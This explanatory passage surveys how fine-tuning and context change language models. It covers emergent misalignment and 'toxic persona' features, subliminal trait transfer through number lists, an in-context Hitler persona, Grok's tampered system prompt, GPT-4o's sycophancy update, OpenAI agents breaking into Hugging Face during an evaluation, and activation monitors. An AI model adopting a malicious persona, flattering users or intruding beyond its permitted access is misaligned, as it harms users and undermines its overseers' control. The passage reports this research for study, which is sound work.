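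The researchers kept the ten features with the strongest effect. The most powerful responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm. Strengthening these features made the original model misaligned, and weakening them made the misaligned models behave better. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the features themselves.

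Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character in pre-training. Fine-tuning on thousands of bad answers can reduce the loss either by teaching the model each mistake separately or by making a malicious or careless character more likely, which raises the probability of all the bad answers at once. That character also has views on money, politics and medicine, so answers on those subjects change too. The teaching control fits this account, because a helpful assistant would also write flawed code for a teacher who asked for it.

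Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and it too became misaligned. The grader supplied only a score, which is far too little information to describe a full villainous character, so the model probably had something like one already. In its written reasoning, it sometimes referred to itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy persona".

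One weakness of this evidence is that the researchers found the features by examining models that were already misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the relevant directions before any misaligned model existed. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text that might have produced these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

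The account is still incomplete. Models trained on different bad datasets misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any of these patterns. The account also doesn't fully explain why some questions bring out the effect and others don't. However, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could partly predict which questions it would later answer badly.

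### Reversing and preventing it

After training GPT-4o on insecure code, Wang and colleagues trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%, though that model remained more likely to write insecure code. This pattern fits the persona explanation, under which good advice on any subject makes the helpful character more likely again, but only secure code corrects the coding habit.

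Dubiński and colleagues found that such a repair can leave some misalignment that the standard test misses. They trained misaligned GPT-4o models on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless answers, after which the models looked normal in that test. When a system prompt told the models to format their answers as Python code, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times as high as without the prompt, though still only 0.41%.

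Mixing good and bad data from the start produced a much larger gap. GPT-4o models trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the Python instruction and almost never without it. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark mentioned a fishing trip instead.

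Researchers have also tried to prevent the problem during training. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared several methods and got the best results by interleaving safe examples with the customer's data. These examples were much more predictable to an aligned model than to a misaligned one, so that training on each would strongly favour the aligned model's behaviour. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) interleaved examples of a model describing itself. On GPT-4.1, this worked better than interleaving ordinary helpful data, but the comparison used a single dataset, and the highest proportion added 50% more examples to the training run.

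Inoculation prompting takes less work because it adds no training examples. During training, the developer puts an instruction in the context that accounts for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and removes it afterwards. This makes the model less likely to learn to behave badly by default. Anthropic has used the method in training its own models. In tests by Dubiński and colleagues, it reduced misalignment on ordinary prompts, but misaligned answers returned under some harmless instructions, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". This happened less when the model trained on its own answers, as in reinforcement learning. These methods are still useful, but developers who use them need to test the model on prompts that resemble the training data as well as on general ones.

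### Subliminal learning

An expert reading the training examples that cause emergent misalignment could find the faults in them, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) described a case in which the examples had no faults to find. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only the replies that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers and trained a "student" model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose cats more often than it had before this training. They called this subliminal learning, and they also got a teacher to pass on misalignment through other kinds of data.

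Cloud and colleagues saw the effect between copies of the same model and mostly failed to get it between different ones. Their theoretical explanation relies on the student and teacher having the same starting weights. A simplified version goes as follows. Let the student's weights be W and the teacher's W + d, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For a given prompt, let J be the grid of numbers that gives how fast each output score changes with each weight. The teacher's scores then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

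ΔW = η JᵀJd

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

d · ΔW = η |Jd|²

which is a square and so can't be negative. Whatever the prompt is about, a small step moves the student partly in the teacher's direction, unless the two models already agree on it.

Suppose a model has two weights, and its score on number prompts is their sum. Adding 0.2 to the first weight gives the teacher its trait and also raises its score on numbers by 0.2. A student that starts from the original weights and trains to match this score with a step size of 0.5 adds 0.1 to each weight. It now matches the teacher on numbers, and it has also picked up half of the change that produces the trait. A student with a different starting point might use its first weight for something else, in which case the same change wouldn't produce the trait.

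The derivation assumes small changes and a student that sees the teacher's exact scores. A list of numbers reveals those scores only roughly, and a positive overlap doesn't guarantee that the trait becomes strong enough to notice. In practice the effect is inconsistent. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. In Qwen it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. After one training run, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its replies about favourite animals with the system prompt used in training, and in 13.0% with no system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%.

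Two early conclusions about subliminal learning now look too strong. Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning, so it isn't purely a product of LoRA. They also produced it between models with different starting weights, though much more weakly. When the teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the typical increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the pre-training data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. These were very small models, but the results suggest that the effect doesn't strictly require a shared starting point, though it is far stronger with one.

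### Checking data by reading it

A person reading Cloud and colleagues' filtered numbers would have no grounds for removing any of them, but statistical tests might find a pattern in some cases. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, and in Pythia models this preserved 40% to 92% of the effect. Much of the trait was therefore transmitted through the teacher's unusual preference for certain numbers, which someone with normal data for comparison could detect. In the larger OLMo models, the same replacement preserved only 5% to 36% of the effect, so most of it depended on something other than number frequencies.

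Traits can pass through ordinary prose as well. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that student models picked up an animal preference from faithful paraphrases. A preference for dolphins rose by about 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, so removing passages that mention the trait wouldn't have prevented this. The preference rose by about 18 points when the text contradicted it.

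Reading the data can still catch openly harmful examples, and an expert may catch wrong advice, but reading can't show that a set of correct SQL queries will weaken refusals. A customer also needs to know where the data came from and, if a model wrote it, to test that model for unwanted traits. Then the customer has to test the fine-tuned model on harmful requests as well as on the new task. Checking the model's internal features might give an earlier warning. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while their behavioural test still showed no misalignment.

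### From the laboratory to a company's data

The refusal results apply most directly to commercial use, because companies fine-tune models for tasks like SQL, maths and summarising, and the researchers trained GPT-4.1 through the same service that companies use. But the researchers then sent the models direct requests for harmful help, which a railway's passengers would rarely make. The percentages apply only when someone makes such a request, and even then a filter outside the model might block the request or the reply.

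Emergent misalignment is less likely to arise by accident. Most of the experiments used thousands of deliberately wrong answers. Wang and colleagues saw misalignment in the standard test only once the share of bad data reached 25% to 75%, depending on the subject. When they trained on ordinary data written by people, they found broad misalignment only if the resulting model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Rewarding a model for cheating on real programming tasks increased deception but didn't cause broad misalignment.

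A more realistic risk is a dataset with some bad material in it. Suppose a software company trains a model on its own past code, and one file in twenty has a security flaw. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture with 5% insecure code still gave some misaligned answers when they had to reply in a code-like format. The other 95% of their mixture was general conversation, so the result might be different for a company whose good examples are also code. However, the company's model would mostly reply in a code-like format, which a standard safety test would seldom use.

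Subliminal learning needs a teacher with an unusual trait and, for a strong effect, a student built on the same model. Data written by people doesn't meet these conditions. A company could meet them by generating training data with its own customised model and then training another copy of the same base model on it. Even then, the trait may not grow. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracked seven traits through repeated rounds of such training, and in most runs they faded or held steady.

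These laboratory experiments show that the effects are possible and, for refusals, that ordinary data is enough to cause them. None of the experiments measured how often the customised models that companies run have any of these problems. Their results can't be used to estimate a rate for commercial fine-tuning as a whole, because the size of each effect depended heavily on the model, the data and the training settings.

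## Adapting a model in context instead

A company that wants to avoid the side effects of fine-tuning can often get the behaviour it needs by adding text to the context of each request, such as instructions, worked examples, documents or notes about the user. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model picks up a task or a fact from such text, although the weights don't change.

### How added text changes an answer

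Before any fine-tuning, the law firm's assistant gave "Dear" a probability of 0.10. If the firm adds "Open every letter with Dear" to the system prompt, that probability might rise to 0.95 with the same weights. The attention layers let the instruction influence every token after it, and training has made the model likely to follow such instructions.

A model can follow examples without an instruction. If a firm pastes in three of its old letters, the model will probably copy the way they open. Documents supply facts. When a passenger asks about refunds, a railway's software can find the relevant policy page and paste it above the question, so the answer can reflect a change made that morning. A stored memory can supply facts about one user in the same way. Context can also supply dangerous knowledge that a developer filtered out of the pre-training data, which limits how much that filtering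 can achieve.

The effect ends when the software stops sending the text, because the model carries nothing over between requests. If the firm deletes its instruction and starts a new conversation, the probability of "Dear" returns to 0.10. In an old conversation, the probability may stay high because the letters the assistant has already written are still in the context and act as examples. A memory feature may also have saved a note about the firm's preference. To remove the instruction's effect completely, the firm has to remove those letters and any saved note too.

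### How ChatGPT remembers a user

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes how one such feature worked in October 2026. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Saved memories are details the user asked ChatGPT to remember or that it saved because they seemed useful. The older version keeps them as a list, while the newer one continually updates a broader summary.

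ChatGPT searches a user's history when relevant information is likely to improve the answer, rather than for every reply. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. ChatGPT may take the earlier remark into account. A list of sources may appear below the reply, though it may not include everything that shaped the answer.

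Deleting a fact can take several steps, because it may be stored in several places. Suppose a user mentions an illness and later wants ChatGPT to forget it. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring it up but doesn't delete the source. Deleting the chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat, so the user has to delete both. The user also has to delete any file that contains the information and disconnect any app that does. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

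Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, so ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. A user can avoid this by opening a temporary chat, which never creates or updates memories. OpenAI may also make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, and users can't turn this off in the memory settings.

### Context and fine-tuning compared

| | Changing the context | Fine-tuning |
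|---|---|---|
| Whom it reaches | Anyone whose requests include the text: one conversation, one user with a stored memory, or everyone under a shared system prompt | Everyone whose requests go to the changed weights or use the adapter |
| How long it lasts | As long as the software keeps sending the text | As long as someone keeps running those weights |
| How much it can teach | Whatever fits in the context and the model can use at once; well suited to facts and rules | Patterns from thousands of examples or more; less reliable for facts that the model must use in new ways |
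| Cost per use | Extra input tokens with every request, often at a discount for cached text | No extra tokens after training, though the provider may charge more for a customised model |
| Who can read it | The people who wrote it and the service that processes it; users often can't see a system prompt | Nobody can read it in the weights; the training data shows what the trainer intended but not every effect |
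| How to undo it | Delete the text and any copies in memories or earlier replies | Remove the adapter or reload a saved snapshot |
| What outranks it | System and developer messages outrank a user's text, if the model follows its training | No message outranks it, because training changes how the model responds to messages, including how well it follows the ranking |

Which method costs less depends mainly on how many requests the company sends. A 2,000-token instruction sent with a million requests adds up to 2 billion input tokens. Prices vary widely between models, so this example assumes $1 per million input tokens, $4 per million output tokens and a tenth of the normal input price for cached text. A shared system prompt is well suited to caching because it comes first and is the same every time.

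The company could instead fine-tune the model to behave as the instruction describes. Training on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, with three passes through the data, would process 3 million tokens and cost $30 at $10 per million. The provider might also charge 50% more to run the customised model. A million requests, each with another 500 input tokens and 300 output tokens, would cost $1,700 on the standard model, so the surcharge would add $850.

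| Method | Added cost over a million requests |
|---|---|
| Instruction without caching | $2,000 |
| Instruction with caching | about $200 |
| Fine-tuning without a surcharge | $30 |
| Fine-tuning with a 50% surcharge | $880 |

Without a surcharge, the training run pays for itself after 15,000 requests if the provider doesn't cache the instruction, and after 150,000 if it does. With the surcharge, fine-tuning never becomes cheaper than the cached instruction, because the surcharge on each request ($0.00085) is more than the cached instruction costs ($0.0002). Staff time may matter more than any of these costs, since writing and checking 1,000 examples at five minutes each would take about 83 hours.

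### What a model learns each way

A model can also learn different things from the same material in context than through fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They invented facts so that the model couldn't already know them, then either fine-tuned the model on those facts or put them in its context. They then tested whether it could draw conclusions that the text implied but didn't state.

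One dataset from earlier work had 3,600 training sentences about fictional celebrities, such as a director called Daphne Barrington. For some celebrities, the sentences always gave the name before the description. The test gave the description and offered four names. With all the sentences in its context, the model got almost every answer right. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, although guessing would have scored about 25%. It always preferred names that had come after a description during training, and the right names never had.

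The loss function helps explain this failure. Training on a sentence that begins with "Daphne Barrington" and ends with her film raises the probability of the film given the name, but does not directly raise the probability of the name given the film. When the sentence is in the context, the model can use it in either direction.

The advantage of context was smaller in other tests. One used 100 comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and asked about them in reverse. Another used 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words replacing the real ones. Models fine-tuned on these articles got some reversals right, perhaps because other facts in the articles supported the same answer. Putting the articles in context still worked better overall, but it barely helped with categories that had only one fact in the articles.

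Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by having a model read the training data in its context and write rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, which they added to the training set. Fine-tuning on this larger set did about as well as putting the original data in context on the celebrity test, and often better on the articles. The conclusions were already implicit in the original data, but ordinary fine-tuning hadn't enabled the model to use them.

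These results may not generalise far. The main experiments used a single model, and adapting a smaller version of it in context worked less well than fine-tuning on some tests. Adapting the model in context also became much less effective when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. For the largest datasets, they put only about an eighth of the documents in the context, partly because longer contexts confused the model.

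Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, tested patterns instead of facts and got a different result. They invented languages of token strings with strict grammars and taught them to 18 open-weight models from up to 1,024 example strings. A model passed if it gave valid new strings a higher probability than invalid ones. Fine-tuning usually did better on strings from the same language, and the two methods did equally well on strings from other languages. In-context results also varied much more than fine-tuning results with the model's size and the tokens used in the language. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters, so larger ones might learn such patterns better from context.

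Together, the two studies suggest that the law firm should put the facts of a case in the context, where the model can combine them freely, and consider fine-tuning for a house style shared by thousands of letters. They also suggest that if the firm does fine-tune on facts, it should include the conclusions it wants the model to draw in the training data.

### Misaligned answers from context alone

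A model can behave badly even if its weights are left unchanged. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example exchanges. Each exchange asked whether the model would say a given statement, and the yes-or-no answer matched a psychopathic, Machiavellian or narcissistic personality. As the researchers added examples, the model's answers to new questions changed slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off.

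They explained this S-shaped curve with Bayes' rule. Let c be the personality, c′ its absence and x the examples. Then

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The left side is the log-odds of the personality after the model has read the examples. The right side adds the log of the starting odds to the evidence from the examples. Suppose the starting odds are 1 to 1,000 and each example triples them. The probability of the personality is then 2.6% after three examples, 42% after six and 95% after nine. Each example adds the same amount to the log-odds, but it changes the model's behaviour much more when the probability is near 50%. In the real data, later examples added less evidence than earlier ones. After adjusting for this, the researchers' formula gave predictions that had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers on data they had held back.

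The examples and test questions in that study concerned the same personality, so it did not test whether misbehaviour spreads to other subjects, as it does in emergent misalignment. Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested this in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a 2026 forum post. They gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers containing harmless facts about Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and favourite music, without naming him. After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. Its average score for good behaviour on five unrelated questions, as judged by another model, fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53. A filter for harmful text would probably not have blocked any of the facts.

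The drop was smaller on a broader set of 38 questions, from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 was also more resistant, and its score on the original five questions stayed between 70 and 80. Other datasets that change a model's character through fine-tuning, including lists of German cities and old bird names, had essentially no effect in context, even with 90 examples. The researchers suggest that context can only bring out a character that the model already knows well from pre-training.

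It is also unclear how deeply such a change affects the model. A reader who tried to repeat the experiment found that Llama often wrote that the questions seemed to describe someone. In reply, Berczi and colleagues agreed that the effect of context is "largely role-play" and said their early experiments suggested fine-tuning makes a model adopt a character more fully. They still think both methods shift the same underlying odds of the model adopting the character. If so, fine-tuning would change the starting odds, and text in the context would add evidence for or against the character.

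Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on facts about Hitler, then gave it examples of an ordinary AI assistant's answers in its prompt. The examples recovered 68% of the lost good behaviour after two passes of training, but only 14% after five. A company therefore can't count on a good system prompt to correct a badly fine-tuned model.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found evidence that fine-tuning and prompting work differently. They measured the distance between the original model's internal activity on each test question and its average activity on the fine-tuning prompts. Models trained on bad advice or insecure code gave more harmful answers to the closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. When the researchers instead used a prompt to bring out an evil character, distance made no difference. They concluded that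 harmful fine-tuning doesn't simply switch a model to an evil character.

This challenges the persona account that Wang and colleagues proposed, though a weaker version might survive if the character becomes more likely mainly on prompts that resemble the training data. The correlation may also have another cause. For three of the four datasets, the questions closer to the training data were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something harmful. The insecure code data did not have this problem and still showed the correlation.

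### A prompt change that reached everyone at once

Context often affects only one conversation, but a system prompt can reach as many people as the weights do. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

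xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company reversed the change, said that the person had got around its review process for prompts, and promised further checks. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, and that Grok's system prompts have since appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

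According to xAI, nobody had altered the weights. Changing them would have required a training run or a replacement snapshot, whereas one edit to the prompt affected anyone on X who asked the bot a question. The prompt was also easier to repair, because staff could read the offending instruction and delete it. A company that guards its weights but lets one employee edit the system prompt therefore still lets that employee quickly change the service for everyone.

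### Cases between context and weights

Text in a model's context can later become training data. For personal ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it doesn't train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces. If a user deletes a memory, ChatGPT stops using it for personalisation, but the deletion can't change the weights of a model that OpenAI has already trained on the conversation.

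A developer can also deliberately turn a prompt into weights, a technique known as prompt distillation or context distillation. The developer runs the model with a long instruction, collects its replies, and then trains the model to give the same replies without the instruction. In symbols, training looks for new weights W′ that minimise the average of

KL( p(· | instruction, x; W) ‖ p(· | x; W′) )

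over many prompts x. Suppose the law firm's instruction raises "Dear" from 0.10 to 0.90. Before training, the two sets of probabilities are 1.76 apart by this measure. The gap reaches zero when the model gives "Dear" a probability of 0.90 without the instruction.

The firm then saves the cost of sending the instruction, but staff can no longer read the rule or change it by editing a sentence. The training can also unintentionally change the model's responses to other prompts, and the model may fail to follow parts of the instruction that the training prompts never called for. If the instruction required a different greeting for judges but no training prompt involved a letter to a judge, the model would have had no examples of that rule.

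A company could also store what a model learns about each user in a separate LoRA adapter. At 35 MB each, the size that Hu and colleagues calculated for GPT-3, adapters for a million users would take 35 TB. A 2,000-token text memory needs only about 8 KB, or 8 GB for a million users. A text memory can also move to a new model unchanged, but every adapter would have to be retrained for a new base model. If a user asked the company to forget a single fact, it could delete a line from a text memory, whereas with an adapter it would probably have to retrain.

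Test-time training changes a model's weights only temporarily. The software adjusts them to fit the current task and can discard the adjustment afterwards, so the effect lasts no longer than an instruction in the context would.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, went further and trained a model to produce its own updates. Their system, SEAL, works as follows:

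1. The model reads a new passage in its context and writes a "self-edit", which in this case is a list of statements that follow from the passage.
2. The software fine-tunes a LoRA adapter on these statements.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The researchers train the model to write more self-edits like the ones that led to the best answers.

They tested SEAL on Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows how many questions it answered correctly without the passage.

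| Training data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own statements, before SEAL training | 39.7% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| SEAL | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, which fits what Lampinen and colleagues found about facts. In both studies, the model learned more when the training data also stated what the text implied. SEAL's gain is still modest, because the passages were simple enough for the original model to understand fully in context.

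SEAL is also slow to train. Testing one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds because it required fine-tuning a model and then testing it. One round used 50 passages with five self-edits each, so it would take two to three hours if the tests ran one after another. More seriously, the model gradually got worse at questions about earlier passages as the researchers applied successive self-edits. The method also needs ready-made questions to score each self-edit, and most new documents don't come with them.

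*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) builds on SEAL but defines a self-edit more broadly, as any procedure a system can run to change itself so that it later does better at a task. This could include rewriting the software around the model. The paper's experiments keep SEAL's restriction that self-edits only produce training data and settings for a fixed method of updating the weights.

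A model that kept updating itself would be hard to check. Even harmless training can weaken refusals, so each update could require new safety tests, whose results would apply only until the next update. If each user had a separate copy, the developer would have to test every copy or accept that some might behave differently from the one it had tested.

The public documentation for two of the largest AI services does not describe anything like this. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's memory as information that the service looks up when relevant and that users can correct or delete, not as weights trained for each person. Anthropic's policy of never updating the weights behind an existing model ID rules out a Claude model that changes its own weights under the same ID.

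## The developer's own updates and its internal controls

A developer can retrain a shared model several times without giving it a new name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year in ChatGPT. By then, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so each update could reach far more people than a customer's fine-tuned model would.

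### From proposal to service

An update starts with staff choosing a behaviour to change. OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave, and staff look for changes that would bring a model closer to it. For example, they might want the model to ask a question when a request is unclear. They would then need examples of a good assistant asking about unclear requests and answering clear ones directly. Without examples of clear requests, the model might learn to ask every time.

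OpenAI then trains the model with supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning. Several reward signals score each reply on whether it is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. Engineers test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one candidate model.

Automated tests then measure skills such as maths and coding, as well as personality. Experienced staff also talk to the model at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations cover malicious requests and sensitive subjects such as suicide, and a bad result can block the launch. Finally, the company runs an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of people who still have the old one.

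Who signs off depends on the company and the risk. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, lists a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI that evaluates models and reports to company leadership and a board committee. At Google DeepMind, internal councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. These arrangements are mainly for severe risks, so a change in a model's personality might not trigger them.

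The developer can then release the update in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, went first to a limited set of organisations. A small first stage limits the harm from a bad update, but it may be too small to reveal a rare fault. If a fault appears in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

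1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 test conversations. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 test conversations. Someone also has to recognise the fault, which is harder when each reply looks reasonable by itself.

If the developer finds a problem through monitoring, it can switch requests back to the previous snapshot, though users' conversations and saved memories may still contain text from the newer one.

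### Snapshots, aliases and retirement

Companies that build on a model through an API can often choose when to accept new weights. A dated name such as `gpt-4.1-nano-2025-04-14` refers to one snapshot, while an alias such as `chat-latest` can later move to another. People who use ChatGPT usually get whatever version OpenAI is running.

| | Dated snapshot | Moving alias | Chat app |
|---|---|---|---|
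| When new weights arrive | When the customer changes the name in its software | When the developer moves the alias | When the developer updates the app |
| Testing beforehand | The customer can compare old and new before switching | Possible only if the developer offers the new snapshot separately first | Usually only for people in an early trial |
| If the new weights are worse | The customer can stay on the old snapshot | The customer can switch to a dated snapshot, if one is available | Users wait for the developer to act |
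| If the old weights have a flaw | The customer keeps the flaw until it switches | The fix arrives automatically | The fix arrives automatically |

A dated snapshot gives a customer more control, but only until the developer retires it. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, including chat models with "latest" in their names. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any notice period for safety or legal reasons, and it sometimes lets a customer pay for dedicated capacity to keep a model running after its shutdown date.

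On 22 April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` on 23 October. A railway company that had used this snapshot since its release could have kept the same weights for almost two and a half years. After the announcement, it would have had six months to test its refund questions on the recommended replacement, GPT-5.5, and rewrite any instructions that no longer worked.

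A model's retirement is harder for customers who have fine-tuned it, because an adapter works only with the weights it was trained on. When OpenAI retired an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024, it let the fine-tuned versions continue, but it now shuts down fine-tuned models when it retires their base model. It recommends ordinary base models as replacements for the fine-tuned models it is shutting down in October 2026. A law firm that had fine-tuned a model on its house style would have to train again to get that style back, and OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new training.

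### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas.

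The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also found that a user's stored memories could sometimes worsen sycophancy, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly.

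A simplified example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give an honest or a flattering reply, and the main reward signal gives the honest reply one more point. Three additions each favour the flattering reply by 0.4 points. Under the formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the odds of the honest reply are e^(lead/β), where the lead is its advantage in points. With β = 0.2, the results are as follows.

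| Additions | Lead of the honest reply | Share of honest replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 99% |
| One | 0.6 | 95% |
| Two | 0.2 | 73% |
| All three | −0.2 | 27% |

An engineer who tested each addition separately would see the share of honest replies fall by about four percentage points each time, and might accept that in return for another benefit. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's post-mortems don't include the real ones.

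The automated test results generally looked good, including those for behaviour, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. Its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the launch process. The A/B test was also weak because it counted thumbs-up ratings as a sign of success, and training had just rewarded the model for earning them.

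Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check, and several were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back the update despite positive measurements. It launched the update, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

Staff monitored the new model over the weekend and could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night, they changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday, they began returning users to the earlier version of GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

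Outsiders could not easily identify the cause of the flattery. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and pointed to wording that might have caused it. OpenAI attributed the problem mainly to training. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune he was concerned that the company had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from the company's stated goals, since its Model Spec has a section on avoiding sycophancy.

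In its first explanation, on 29 April, OpenAI said the update had relied too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let more users test models before release and offer a choice of default personalities. In a second explanation, on 2 May, it said it would treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on trials more weight in launch decisions and consider an opt-in trial phase. Because it had not proactively announced this update, it promised to announce even subtle ones in future and list their known limitations.

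### Stopping training and withholding a release

In 2026, OpenAI began to intervene earlier, during training. That July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, some of its agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. OpenAI also found that Astra, still in development, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

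OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August, after setting new security requirements.

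During the pause, OpenAI isolated risky programs from the internet more strictly and expanded its monitoring. Small classifiers now monitor a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring increases the computing needed for the activity it covers by about 20%.

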